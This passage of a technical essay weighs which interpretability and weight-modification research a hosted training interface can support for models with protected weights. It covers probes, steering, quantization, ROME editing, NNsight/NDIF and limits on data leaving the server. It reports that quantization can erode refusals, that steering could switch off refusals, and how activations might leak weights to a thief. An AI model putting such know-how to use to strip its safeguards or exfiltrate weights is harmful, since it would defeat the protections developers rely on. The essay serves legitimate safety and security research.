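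In a simpler kind of weight research, researchers subtract one checkpoint of a model from another and look for structure in the difference, as the study of intruder dimensions did. A Tinker user can compare a base model with its adapted version this way, because the difference is just the adapter, which the user can download. But a researcher who wants to compare two stages of pretraining, or a model before and after full fine-tuning, needs both sets of weights.

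### Is the residual stream enough?

Readers of Redwood Research's post disagreed about how much of this work an extended interface could support. One thought that calls for reading and changing activations would add a lot of complexity and might cover only a small subset of research. Another estimated that a significant majority of interpretability on frontier models would be possible if users could save residual-stream vectors and add to them, even at a single layer. A third agreed, saying that the field has largely stopped swapping attention patterns between prompts and now works almost entirely with the residual stream. Someone also suggested going through the most important techniques one by one, mainly to see which would cause practical problems for a server. The table goes through techniques in this way and lists what each must read or change.

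| Technique | What it reads or changes | Is the residual stream enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | One layer | Yes |
| Steering vector | One layer, read and changed | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoder | Usually one layer, for very many tokens | Yes |
| Autoencoder on two models | The same layer of both models | Yes |
| Numbers inside a rank-1 adapter | The input to every adapted matrix | For five of the seven matrices per layer |
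| Transcoder attribution graph | Every feed-forward layer, attention patterns, gradients and some weights | No |
| Parameter decomposition | Every weight matrix, with altered copies at each step | No |
| Comparison of two checkpoints | Both sets of weights | No, unless they differ only by an adapter |

In the adapter row, the query, key and value matrices and two of the three feed-forward matrices take the rescaled residual stream as input. The other two matrices take intermediate results inside the attention and feed-forward parts as input.

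The optimistic readers are right about the methods that detect or influence behaviour. Researchers have already used these methods on very large models, and support for them is growing. *vLLM-Lens*, a plugin for the widely used inference program vLLM, lets users retrieve residual-stream vectors or supply steering vectors per request.

A single layer is less adequate than the estimate implies, because an autoencoder on the last layer could account for everything the model outputs while revealing nothing about how earlier layers computed it. Current work also still uses attention patterns, which residual-stream access doesn't provide. *vLLM Hook v0* (Ko and Chen, 2026) describes another plugin for vLLM, and one of its examples is a method that detects adversarial prompts from attention patterns.

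For research that tries to explain a model's computation, pessimism about adapter-based interfaces is more justified than optimism, because attribution graphs and parameter decomposition need access that a residual-stream call can't provide. But parameter decomposition doesn't need a protected model yet. Bushnaq and colleagues worked with a model more than 10,000 times smaller than Kimi K2 Thinking, and they can still use small models to make the method more robust and reduce the compute it needs.

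If the method scales, its results will need as much protection as the weights. The pieces add up to the original matrices, apart from a small remainder, so anyone who has them can rebuild most of the model. In the 67-million-parameter model, the 10,000 active pieces contain 15 to 38 million numbers, depending on how many belong to the larger matrices, compared with about 28 million in the original matrices. A researcher could publish descriptions of what the pieces do, but not the pieces themselves.

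## Pruning, quantization and weight editing

Developers also change a trained model's weights directly. Pruning sets some weights to zero, quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, and editing rewrites part of a matrix so that the model gives a new answer to a particular question. All three need the weight matrices, as parameter decomposition does, and produce a changed copy of the model.

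To see whether an adapter could stand in for such a change, subtract the old matrix from the new one:

D = W' − W

An adapter can exactly reproduce a change to a weight matrix only if the rank of the change is no higher than the adapter's rank. Editing one fact can produce a rank-1 change, which an adapter can easily reproduce. Pruning and quantization normally produce full-rank changes, which no adapter of a practical size can reproduce exactly.

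### Pruning

Magnitude pruning is the simplest method. The developer chooses what share of a matrix's weights to remove and sets those with the smallest absolute values to zero. The zeros save memory and computation if the software that runs the model can skip them.

Magnitude pruning works on small networks but does poorly on large models, according to *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025). Some activations in a large model are consistently much larger than the rest, so a small weight that multiplies one of them can affect the output more than a large weight that multiplies an activation near zero.

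Sun and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, introduced a method called Wanda that takes activations into account. The developer first runs some sample text through the model. For each input j of a matrix, they add up the squared activations over all the tokens and take the square root, which gives a size ‖Xⱼ‖. Each weight then gets a score:

Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖

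Each row of the matrix produces one output. Wanda sets the lowest-scoring weights in each row to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

Suppose a row has the weights 0.9, 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1, and its inputs have sizes of 1, 10, 1 and 2. Wanda multiplies each weight's absolute value by its input size, which gives scores of 0.9, 2.0, 0.5 and 0.2. Magnitude pruning would remove half the row by deleting 0.2 and 0.1, while Wanda would delete −0.5 and 0.1. Wanda keeps the weight of 0.2 because its input has a size of 10.

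Wanda does about as well as SparseGPT, a slower method that adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the removed ones. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) points out that Wanda needs no weight updates. Someone inside an AI company can therefore try it easily, but a Tinker caller cannot read the weights and activations or set weights to zero.

A caller can't reproduce pruning by training an adapter. The adapter deletes a weight Wᵢⱼ only if its product BA equals −Wᵢⱼ at that position. Deleting half the weights in a 4096 × 4096 matrix sets about 8.4 million such conditions, and a rank-32 adapter has only one parameter for every 32 conditions.

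Structured pruning, which *Bielik-Minitron-7B* applies to a Polish language model, removes larger parts such as whole neurons. It saves computation by making the weight matrices smaller, which changes the architecture. A rank-32 adapter could in principle zero out 32 neurons' columns in a matrix, since zeroing each column is a rank-1 change, but the server would still multiply by the full matrix.

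### Quantization

Models often store weights as 16-bit numbers. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values. A common method splits each matrix into small groups of weights, finds the range of each group and divides it into 15 equal steps of size s:

q = round((w − w_min) / s)

w ≈ w_min + s · q

Four-bit quantization stores a whole number q, from 0 to 15, for each weight, and a step size s and minimum w_min for each group of weights. The restored weight is w_min + s × q. If the weights in a group run from −0.75 to 0.75, s is 0.1. A weight of 0.23 becomes q = 10, which stands for 0.25, so the rounding error is 0.02. With groups of 64 weights and 16-bit values for s and w_min, the method uses 4.5 bits per weight. A 4096 × 4096 matrix of 16-bit weights shrinks from 33.6 to 9.4 megabytes.

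Rounding moves a weight by at most half a quantization step. *QuantiBias* (2026) notes that the expected squared error is therefore proportional to 2^(−2b), where b is the number of bits. Each bit removed quadruples this error, so 4-bit rounding has roughly 256 times the squared error of 8-bit rounding.

Calibration-based methods use sample text to reduce the damage from quantization. Activation-aware weight quantization (AWQ) multiplies a column of weights by a factor before rounding and divides the matching activation by the same factor, which would leave the output unchanged if there were no rounding. The rounding error stays about the same size, because it depends on the quantization step s, but it now multiplies a smaller activation. For example, an activation of 10 and a weight error of 0.02 put the output off by 0.2. With a factor of 2, the activation becomes 5 and the output is off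 by about 0.1.

The developer can't raise the factors indefinitely, because larger weights widen their group's range, which increases s for every weight in the group. AWQ therefore bases each column's factor on the typical size of its activations, tries several strengths of scaling on the sample text and keeps the one that changes the layer's output least. GPTQ, another popular method, rounds one column at a time and adjusts the remaining columns to offset the error so far.

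*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared several quantization formats on small chat models by measuring the loss that each copy assigned to the original model's own replies to 200 harmless prompts. For Qwen2.5-3B, the loss rose from 0.327 in the original to 0.471 with plain 4-bit rounding and 0.407 with 4-bit AWQ. For Llama-3.2-3B, the original had a loss of 0.203, and the two methods were almost equal, at 0.241 and 0.235 respectively. Rounding to 8 bits made practically no difference to either model.

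Quantization-aware training prepares a model for rounding during training. The developer keeps a full-precision copy of the weights but uses the rounded values in the forward pass, so the loss includes the effect of rounding. Rounding has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same. The backward pass therefore ignores the rounding step, and the optimizer applies the gradient to the full-precision copy. In the example above, the forward pass uses 0.25, but the update changes the stored value of 0.23. If repeated updates push that value below 0.20, it rounds to 0.15 instead.

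A training interface supports neither approach, because the caller can't read the weights, set the precision or train the base model.

### How little of the change fits an adapter

A short calculation gives the share of a rounding error that an adapter could reproduce. Suppose the errors in an n × n matrix are independent, average zero and have typical size e. Their squares add up to about n²e².

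The best approximation of rank r keeps the r strongest parts of the error matrix's singular value decomposition. In a large random matrix, the strongest part has a strength of about 2√n · e, so it accounts for about 4ne² of the total. No other part is stronger, which limits the share that r parts can capture:

r · 4ne² / (n²e²) = 4r/n

For n = 4096 and r = 32, the limit is 128/4096, so the adapter can capture at most about 3% of the squared error, however well the caller trains it. Capturing half would require a rank of about 740. At 16 bits per number, that adapter would take up about 12 megabytes, more than the whole matrix takes at 4.5 bits per weight.

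Changes from fine-tuning are much more concentrated than independent errors. A rank-128 approximation captured roughly half of the change in the models that Dennis and colleagues fine-tuned, but it would capture at most 12.5% of independent errors in a 4096 × 4096 matrix.

Independence is a reasonable assumption for plain rounding, where the error depends on where a weight falls between two steps. It is less accurate for GPTQ, which adjusts some weights to offset errors in others, and for pruning, where D consists of the deleted weights. Wanda also deletes more weights from columns with small inputs, which gives D some structure. An adapter might capture somewhat more than 3% in these cases, but it still cannot exactly copy a half-pruned matrix, given the earlier count of 32 conditions per number.

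The squared size of a weight change doesn't measure its effect on behaviour. A few directions can matter a great deal, so an adapter might learn to imitate some of what a compressed model does. But the caller would need the compressed model's outputs to train the adapter, and someone with access to the weights would have to make that model first.

### Editing one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). ROME changes a single fact a model has learned, such as the city where the Space Needle is, by adding a rank-1 matrix to one feed-forward layer.

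The researchers first looked for where a model recalls such facts. They tested GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 factual statements. For each statement, they ran the model normally, ran it again with the vectors for the subject's tokens scrambled, and then repeated the scrambled run with some internal activations restored to their normal values. Scrambling lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the output of a feed-forward layer at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 points, with the largest effects in the middle layers. Restoring the attention output at the same token recovered at most 1.6 points.

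A feed-forward layer in this model has two weight matrices. The first helps turn the token's vector into a longer vector k, and the second, W, turns k into the layer's output. ROME treats W as a lookup table in which k is the key and Wk is the value stored under it. To store a new value v* under the key k*, it computes

W' = W + Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀ k*)

| Term | Meaning | How ROME obtains it |
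|---|---|---|
| k* | The key for the subject, such as "Space Needle" | Reads k at the subject's last token and averages it over 50 short random openings |
| v* | The layer output that leads the model to the new answer | Replaces the layer's output with a trial vector and improves it by following gradients |
| C | A matrix that records how the entries of k vary together | Reads k over a sample of Wikipedia text |
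| Wk* | The value now stored under the key | Multiplies k* by W |

While searching for v*, ROME also penalises changes in how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the subject as the same kind of thing.

Multiplying W' by k* gives Wk* + Λ · ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*), which simplifies to v*, so the edit works. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk. The factor C⁻¹ makes this number as small as possible on average over the sample text.

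*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) writes the weight update as a column vector, Λ, times a row vector, (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ. This is the formula for a rank-1 adapter with B = Λ and A = (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ. In GPT-2 XL, the edit takes 8,000 numbers, and the matrix it changes has 10 million entries.

Meng and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 statements from a question-answering dataset. The edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 22.2% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, so accuracy on the edited statements alone is weak evidence of how good a method is. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) lists the three measures researchers normally use, which are reliability (whether the model has learned the fact), generalization (whether it also answers rephrased questions correctly) and locality (whether unrelated facts stay the same).

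### Getting the edit into the adapter

An adapter can represent the edit exactly, but a Tinker caller can't compute it, because every term in the table depends on activations or on W, and the search for v* also requires replacing an activation. Even if the caller could compute the edit, Tinker offers no way to load the finished adapter.

Four pages of Thinking Machines' Tinker documentation list no way to upload an adapter from elsewhere. According to *ServiceClient*, the reference page for starting a session, a training run begins from either a named base model or a checkpoint already stored on Tinker. *Manage Checkpoints* describes a kind of checkpoint called "external weights", but this is an export for use outside Tinker. *RestClient* documents a call that copies a checkpoint into another project, but the copy cannot be trained further. The commands in *tinker checkpoint* download adapters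 or send them to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

Other services accept uploaded adapters, including Together AI, which runs adapters trained anywhere, and Fireworks. Fireworks requires a rank from 4 to 64, so a rank-1 edit would need three extra rows and columns of zeros. Customers of both services can generate text with the adapter, which lets them test an edit. An upload call for a protected model would not be enough, though, because the caller still couldn't calculate Λ.

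Each ROME edit to a matrix adds one rank-1 term, so a rank-32 adapter can hold 32 arbitrary edits to the same matrix. The caller could fit more by spreading them over several layers, and Meng and colleagues suspect that any middle layer would work. But researchers now test editing methods with thousands of successive edits, and the sum of 4,000 rank-1 terms in a matrix with 4,096 rows has nearly full rank.

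### How well edits hold up

Recent tests suggest that the original methods damage a model long before that point. Even a single edit can have side effects. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) applied ROME to descriptions of events and measured how well the model kept unrelated knowledge. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this locality score fell from 56.73 to 23.39, while the score for using the new information in related questions rose from 7.08 to 17.38. Both scores fell on an older Llama model.

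A few edits can be fairly harmless by another measure. *KnowledgeSmith* (2025) found that accuracy on the first edited fact fell only from 55.0% to 53.5% over five successive edits, though the first edit had worked only about half the time to begin with.

In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 successive edits. With published settings, scores on the MMLU exam questions fell to the level of guessing in three of the five combinations of model and method. Edit success was still perfect and the usual locality test looked normal, so an evaluation using only these measures would have missed the collapse.

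*Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) found that earlier methods deteriorated significantly with 4,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In *HiEdit* (2026), two methods designed for long sequences of edits scored 0.0 at 8,000 edits. The paper reports that its own method kept most general abilities close to their original level after 10,000 edits and stayed strong up to 20,000. That result comes from the method's developers, and earlier methods also looked good in their developers' first tests.

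Someone using a training interface can avoid the formula and train an adapter on the new fact. In Anand's study, a cautiously tuned adapter went through the same 1,000 edits with no change in its MMLU score, but the edits still did harm. Anand compared the probability a model gave to its own remembered answer with the probability it gave to an answer in a supplied passage. After the edits, the spread of this comparison across unedited facts shrank by 36%, so the model distinguished less between facts it had known well and facts it had known poorly. A Tinker caller could repeat both the training and the measurement, since the measurement needs only log-probabilities.

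*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) also teaches new facts by further training. The training data places each fact in a story, and the model learns to reason with that fact. Accuracy on earlier facts fell only modestly over five batches of edits, with no loss on MMLU. If a researcher only wants the model to know something new, this training is probably a better choice than ROME, and a training interface already supports it. ROME remains useful for testing where a model stores a fact, which requires intervening at a chosen place in the weights.

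### Merging models

Developers sometimes combine several fine-tuned versions of a model by adding up their changes to the base weights:

W' = W + α₁D₁ + α₂D₂

α₁ and α₂ set the strength of each change. If both changes come from adapters, the merged change is α₁B₁A₁ + α₂B₂A₂. Placing α₁B₁ and α₂B₂ side by side and stacking A₁ on top of A₂ gives a single adapter that makes the same change. Two rank-32 adapters combine into one of rank at most 64.

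A Tinker user can download two adapters and merge them on a laptop, but can't load the result back into Tinker. Within the service, they can only approximate the merger by training a new adapter on text sampled from both versions, which takes another training run. If the base model is open, the user can do all the merging outside the service. If its weights are protected, an API call that accepted a list of stored adapters and a strength for each would let the user merge them without the server receiving or revealing a weight matrix. That call wouldn't work for merging fully fine-tuned models, because their changes don't fit in a small adapter.

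### Safety after compression

Pruning and quantization are mainly ways to save money, but safety researchers also need them. According to Kaya, chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies of the model the developer evaluated. DeepSeek's V4 models also get part of their savings from lower precision. If compression changes a model's behaviour, a safety test on the original is weak evidence about the compressed product.

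Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested quantized copies of six open models with up to 7 billion parameters. The copies used AWQ, GPTQ or GGUF, a family of formats popular for running models on personal computers. In 7 of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies, refusal of harmful requests fell by at least 10 points while quality scores improved or stayed within 2 points of the original. The table gives some examples, with changes in percentage points.

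| Model | Method | Change in quality score | Change in refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GGUF, about 2 bits | +2.4 | −12.3 |

The number of bits doesn't explain the pattern. Refusal scores from an AI judge never changed by more than 2.7 points under a 4-bit GGUF format, but they changed by more than 50 in some models under AWQ and GPTQ, which also use 4 bits. The gains in quality are suspicious because compression shouldn't improve a model by 8 points. The quality score compares a reply's wording and meaning with a reference text, so it may reflect changes in style.

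Other studies disagree about how much quantization weakens refusal. *QuantiBias* found that refusal survived while bias in open-ended answers got worse. It suggests that safety training gives models a wide margin in favour of refusing obviously harmful requests, so small errors rarely reverse the decision, whereas choices that training never directly reinforced have narrow margins. It presents this as a mechanistic account, not a proof. A literature review in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) concludes that quantization-aware training tends to weaken the effects of safety training, but that results for rounding after training are inconclusive, with moderate rounding sometimes making models harder to manipulate.

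Averages can hide large changes in individual models. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) measured how often small models refused 250 harmless prompts. Across all the models, the refusal rate was 18.6% at 16 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits. But refusals rose by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a slightly larger model of the same family.

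Compression can also undo earlier safety work. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites a finding that up to 83% of the sensitive information a model had been trained to forget can return after quantization. This is probably because such training changes most weights only slightly, so many round to the same values as before the training. The same could happen to safety training done with an adapter if a company merges the adapter into the base model and then quantizes the result. A researcher who tested only the adapted model through the interface would not notice.

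Some researchers use quantization to repair a model. *Q-realign* (2026) adjusts each layer's rounding parameters so that the model's activations again separate harmful from harmless requests after fine-tuning has weakened that separation. The process took less than 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card for a model with 7 billion parameters. It also needs access to activations and control over the rounding.

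### Finding the weights that matter for safety

If researchers knew which weights support safe behaviour, a company could store those weights at higher precision or check whether later training had altered them. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* proposes protecting critical weights during quantization. Knowing which weights support safe behaviour would also help someone who wanted to disable it, so a company would have reason to restrict that information.

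The evidence so far is modest. Kadadekar picked out the 5% of neurons in each examined layer whose activations differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. These neurons had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the others, but this was true of the compressed copies in general and didn't predict which would refuse less. The single direction in the activations that earlier work found to control refusal didn't predict this either. It hardly moved in any of the copies, including those that had largely stopped refusing. A simple check on how refusals were worded worked better, flagging all ten of the worst copies. That check needs only samples of text, so it would run through an interface that offered the compressed model.

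Weight editing is another way to study where a model stores its values. *CounterMoral* (2026) tests whether editing methods can change a model's moral judgements, using GPT2-XL for the main experiments and Llama-2-7B for a smaller one. Both models are public, so their weights need no protection, and public models are enough for testing whether a method works at all.

### Why a proxy model may not be enough

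Redwood Research was unsure whether quantization research needs the final model. Kaya's study gives the best reason to think that part of it does.

Kaya compared 4-bit copies of three small chat models with the originals, using the same prompts for both. In a test of how easily refusal breaks down, Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content for 24.2% of requests after rounding, up from 18.0%. Kaya also labelled replies by hand, without knowing which copy had written them, and estimated a larger increase of 19.4 points (uncertainty range 6 to 33). On a separate set of adversarial prompts, Llama-3.2-3B complied less often after rounding, with 34.8% of requests instead of 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests written in a similar style, so it wasn't better at recognising harm. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

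Rounding might have produced these results by acting like random noise, in which case any disturbance of the same size would affect a given model similarly, or the exact pattern of rounding errors might matter. To find out, Kaya changed the rounding error D in several ways before adding it to the original weights. Shuffling its entries, or replacing them with random numbers of the same size, moved refusal by up to several points in either direction, but the average effect was close to zero. Reversing the sign of D reversed the change in behaviour. Adding half of D made Llama comply 5.8 points less often, roughly half of the full effect of 10.3, even though its loss had barely changed.

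The pattern therefore matters, and it depends on the particular weights and rounding method. Compressing to a 4-bit GGUF format with 5 bits per weight didn't shift either model, while another format with the same number of bits did shift Qwen2.5-3B. Neither the number of bits nor the loss predicted the result, so Kaya concludes that developers have to compare every compressed copy with its original. A test on a proxy model, or on an early checkpoint of the same model, would measure the effect of a different D. Kadadekar's AWQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B refused less often, while Kaya's plain 4-bit copy of the same model refused more.

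The studies all used small models, and the literature review mentioned above cites evidence that larger models behave more consistently across quantization methods. A frontier model might therefore shift less, but a developer would have to measure that on the frontier model itself. Even 8-bit copies, which did not significantly change the overall rates, changed the verdict on 3 to 10% of prompts, so a test needs many prompts and a harmless change like this one as a baseline.

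Researchers can develop and debug a quantization method on public models, as nearly all the studies above did. Applying it to the final weights requires either access to those protected weights or a call that does the work on the server. Calibration-based methods also have to run sample text through the final model. AWQ, for example, scales the weights based on the model's largest activations. Safety testers don't need the weights, because they can compare the compressed model with the original by sampling from both, provided that the company offers both through the interface.

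## Adding calls that read or change activations

Pruning and editing require the weight matrices, which a provider wants to keep private. Activations are easier to share because the server already computes them whenever it runs the model. A call that copied or changed them at one place in the model would let researchers use probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders.

The call could extend `forward` or `sample`. The caller sends the usual tokens and also names a layer and one or more token positions. The server runs the model up to that layer, where each token has a residual-stream vector x of perhaps 10,000 numbers. At the named positions, the server either copies x or replaces it, for example with x + αv, where v is a steering vector and α its strength. The remaining layers run on the resulting vectors. If the model is generating text, the server repeats this for each new token. The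 server returns the log-probabilities or text, plus any copy the caller asked for.

A change at one position also affects later tokens, because attention in the remaining layers uses information from earlier positions. The change does not affect layers below the named one until it causes the model to generate a different token.

### Four versions of the call

In the simplest version, the server returns the activations, and researchers can fit a probe, train an autoencoder or try an idea that nobody has built a tool for on their own machines. This version suits reading activations better than changing them, because each edit made on the researcher's machine requires sending a vector there and back while the model is paused. Petals, a system that spreads a large model across many people's computers, handles edits this way. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) compares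 Petals with NDIF, which makes the edit on the server. The two were about equally fast at ordinary text processing, but NDIF was much faster when the experiment changed activations.

A provider could also train probes on the server and return only the finished probe. The caller uploads labelled texts and names a layer, and the server collects the activations and fits the probe's weights w and constant b. With 10,000 texts and one vector per text, the server would handle 200 MB of activations and return 20 KB. Researchers could use only the kinds of probe that the provider has programmed. This version also doesn't fully hide the activations. Gradient descent usually starts w at zero and adds multiples of the training activations to it, so training on a single example makes w a rescaled copy of that example's activation. Requiring a minimum number of examples would make individual activations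 harder to recover.

For steering, the caller supplies v and α and gets back text but no internal values. The researcher still needs a way to obtain v, which is usually the difference between two average activations. The server could compute it from two sets of prompts and store it under a name, as Tinker stores checkpoints. A caller might also use steering to switch off a model's refusals. They could do the same by training an adapter, so the risk would not be new to a provider that already monitors training, but the provider would have to monitor the vectors too.

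The most flexible version lets the caller send a small program of permitted operations, such as selecting a position, adding two vectors or taking an average. The server runs the program next to the model and returns only the results that the caller marked. In an example from NNsight's *llms.md*, a guide for AI agents that use the NNsight library, the program runs the prompt "Megan Rapinoe plays the sport of" and keeps the last token's vector at one layer. It then runs "Shaquille O'Neal plays the sport of" twice, once normally and once with the stored vector in place of its own, a technique called activation patching. If the answer changes from basketball to soccer, the vector carried information about the sport. Only the two predicted tokens leave the server.

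### Losses that depend on activations

The same idea could extend training to losses such as the one in circuit breaking, the safeguard that scrambles activations on harmful text. The chain rule splits the gradient here just as it does for losses based on log-probabilities:

∂L/∂θ = Σₜ (∂L/∂xₜ) · (∂xₜ/∂θ)

Here xₜ is the activation for token t and θ is a number in the adapter. The server could return xₜ, let the caller compute the first factor, and then compute the second factor itself. Each token would require sending 20 KB in each direction.

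The caller can instead send a direction v and a strength λ, and the server adds λ(v · x)² to the loss. This discourages the model from using that direction, uses fewer resources, and keeps activations on the server. It works only for penalties that the provider offers.

### NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric

Researchers already send small programs to models that someone else hosts. NNsight is an open-source library, built on PyTorch, for reading and changing a model's internal values. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a service that runs NNsight experiments on large open models. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, Northeastern University developed NDIF with the operators of Delta, a computing cluster at the University of Illinois supported by the US National Science Foundation. NDIF is free for researchers and educators who have a US affiliation or collaborator.

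In the 2024 design, NNsight turned a researcher's code into an intervention graph, which lists the operations and their connections to the model. Some connections carry a value out of the model into the researcher's calculation, and others carry a result back in. The graph can't contain a loop, so a researcher can't use the output of layer 10 to change layer 5 in the same run. In one example, the researcher gives Llama-3.1-8B the prompt "The truth is the" and sets three neurons in the middle of the model to 10 at the last token. The model then continues with "lie" instead of "truth". The intervention takes three lines of code, and one extra setting runs it on NDIF instead of locally.

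NDIF checks the user's key, puts the request in a queue and passes it to machines that already have the model loaded. For very large models, each machine holds only a slice of the weights, so every machine gets the whole graph and one of them gathers the results. The user receives the values they marked for saving. Before submitting a request, a user has to download a version of the model without its weights from Hugging Face. Developers control that download, so they decide who can use their models. Users change parameters on a copy, so they can't damage the model others are using.

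NNsight has since changed how it runs experiments. According to the guide, it now extracts the user's Python code, compiles it and runs it in a separate thread. When the code asks for a layer's output, the thread waits until the model has computed it. For remote runs, a January 2026 revision of NDIF's technical documentation added a section on a whitelist of Python modules, which suggests that the server restricts what the code can use. This matters for a provider with protected weights because a server can check a graph of known operations one by one before running any of them, but it is much harder to predict everything a piece of Python code will do.

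NDIF serves only open models. In April 2026, its home page, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, featured Llama-3.1-405B, the smaller language models gpt-oss-20B and gpt-j-6b, and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell. Another NDIF page mentions smaller Llama 3.1 models and DeepSeek-R1 models. Users can also ask the service to load other models, including training checkpoints, a feature that NDIF (2025) first offered as a pilot.

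Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues wanted researchers to study more capable models. They surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 used models scoring below 40% on the MMLU exam, even though much better open models were available. They suggest this is partly because of the engineering involved, since a model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of GPU memory at 16 bits per weight. An interface that handles this engineering could make large models easier to study than they would be with a copy of the weights.

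By 2026, people had built further tools on top of the service. lmprobe, a small open-source library, fetches activations through NDIF, stores them for reuse, and trains probes on them. In October 2025, NDIF opened a public test of Workbench, a website for exploring the internals of a 405-billion-parameter model without writing code. A 2026 neuroscience conference abstract, *NDIF*, presents the tools as a way to run experiments on language models that researchers can't yet run on brains, such as recording and altering activity across the whole system. On its home page, NDIF claims more than 100 universities and labs and more than 1,000 research citations. Citations are a loose measure of use, because a paper can cite the tools without using them.

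### How much data leaves the server

An activation vector of 10,000 numbers takes up 20 KB at two bytes per number. Researchers often train a sparse autoencoder on about 500 million such vectors, which take up 10 TB. That is about five times the size of the weights of a 975-billion-parameter model such as Inkling, which take up about 2 TB at two bytes each. Storing both at the same lower precision doesn't change the ratio.

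The network can handle 10 TB, which would take about two days to send at 60 MB per second, the speed in Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' comparison with Petals. The difficulty is protecting the weights from theft. One defence is to cap the total data that can leave the servers, so that the weights would take years to get out however a thief disguised them. With a cap of 1 GB a day, 2 TB of weights would take over five years, or about 16 months if the thief first compressed them to 4 bits. A company that lets out 10 TB of activations has to allow enough outgoing data to carry the uncompressed weights five times over.

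The table shows what a cap of 1 GB a day would do to each version of the call, for activations of 10,000 numbers.

| Version | What leaves the server | Effect of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 20 KB per token and layer | Allows 50,000 activations a day, enough for many probes; 500 million would take 27 years |
| Probe trained on the server | 20 KB per probe | Hardly any |
| Steering vector from the caller | Text, at about 4 bytes per token | Hardly any |
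| Small program on the server | Whatever the program saves | Depends on the program: none for activation patching, severe if it saves every activation |

If everyone at the company shares one cap, each researcher's allowance is much smaller. On a team of 100, each researcher could export only 500 activations per day.

Sparse autoencoders could still work if the server trained them. An autoencoder with 160,000 features for 10,000-number activations has two matrices of 1.6 billion numbers each, or 6.4 GB in total, which is about a week's allowance. The researchers could also leave the autoencoder on the server and receive only the features active on each text.

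Alternatively, the company could send activations to a second group of machines that don't hold the weights, and cap only the amount of data that leaves this group. Researchers could apply any method they liked to the activations there. The link between the two groups would have enough bandwidth to carry the weights, so the company would have to guard both groups against intruders, but the second group could have more users than the first.

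### What activations reveal about the weights

Activations could also help someone work out the weights, and how much they reveal depends on where they are read. Someone who reads the activations on both sides of a linear layer, which only multiplies by a matrix, can calculate that matrix. Recovering a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix takes 10,000 readings on each side, or 400 MB in total. That is twice the size of the matrix, so a cap on outgoing data slows this method at least as much as it slows copying the weights directly.

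Readings at a single point in the middle of the model reveal much less. They show the length of the vector and what the model represents there, but not the earlier layers that produced the vector or the later layers that use it. Readings from two neighbouring layers don't reveal the matrices between them either, because that step isn't linear. Someone could still use the readings to train an imitation of the step, which would probably be easier than imitating the whole model from its text.

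Activations at the two ends of the model are less safe to expose than those in the middle, because they can reveal weights. Before the first layer, the residual stream usually holds each token's row from the embedding table, which is one of the weight matrices. After the last layer, only a rescaling step and the unembedding separate the residual stream from the token scores, so an interface that returned both the final activations and the log-probabilities would come close to exposing the inputs and outputs of a linear layer. A provider could avoid these problems by offering activations only from layers well inside the model.

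Ordinary outputs such as log-probabilities can already reveal a model's size and details of its architecture, according to work by Carlini and colleagues (2024) cited in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). This is possible because a model calculates its scores for every token in the vocabulary from a single, much shorter vector. A provider that returns log-probabilities may therefore give away little more by revealing the length of its residual-stream vectors.

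Charnock and colleagues argue that outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities before release, get more reliable results with access to activations, and that companies can provide this access through an interface without handing over the weights. However, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, warn that broad access to some systems may conflict with their security, and list both outside access to models and the prevention of model theft as unsolved problems.

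NNsight's current design would not keep a model's weights secret. It gives users the inputs and outputs of every part of a model, including its linear layers, and the project page from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues lists parameters among the things users can access. Working on a copy protects the shared model from damage but doesn't hide its weights. The weightless version that users download also describes the architecture. None of this matters for open models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say their system takes secrecy into account and companies could adopt it for closed models. That seems right for the general approach, but a company would first have to remove access to parameters and limit readings to a few named points.

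### Costs for the server

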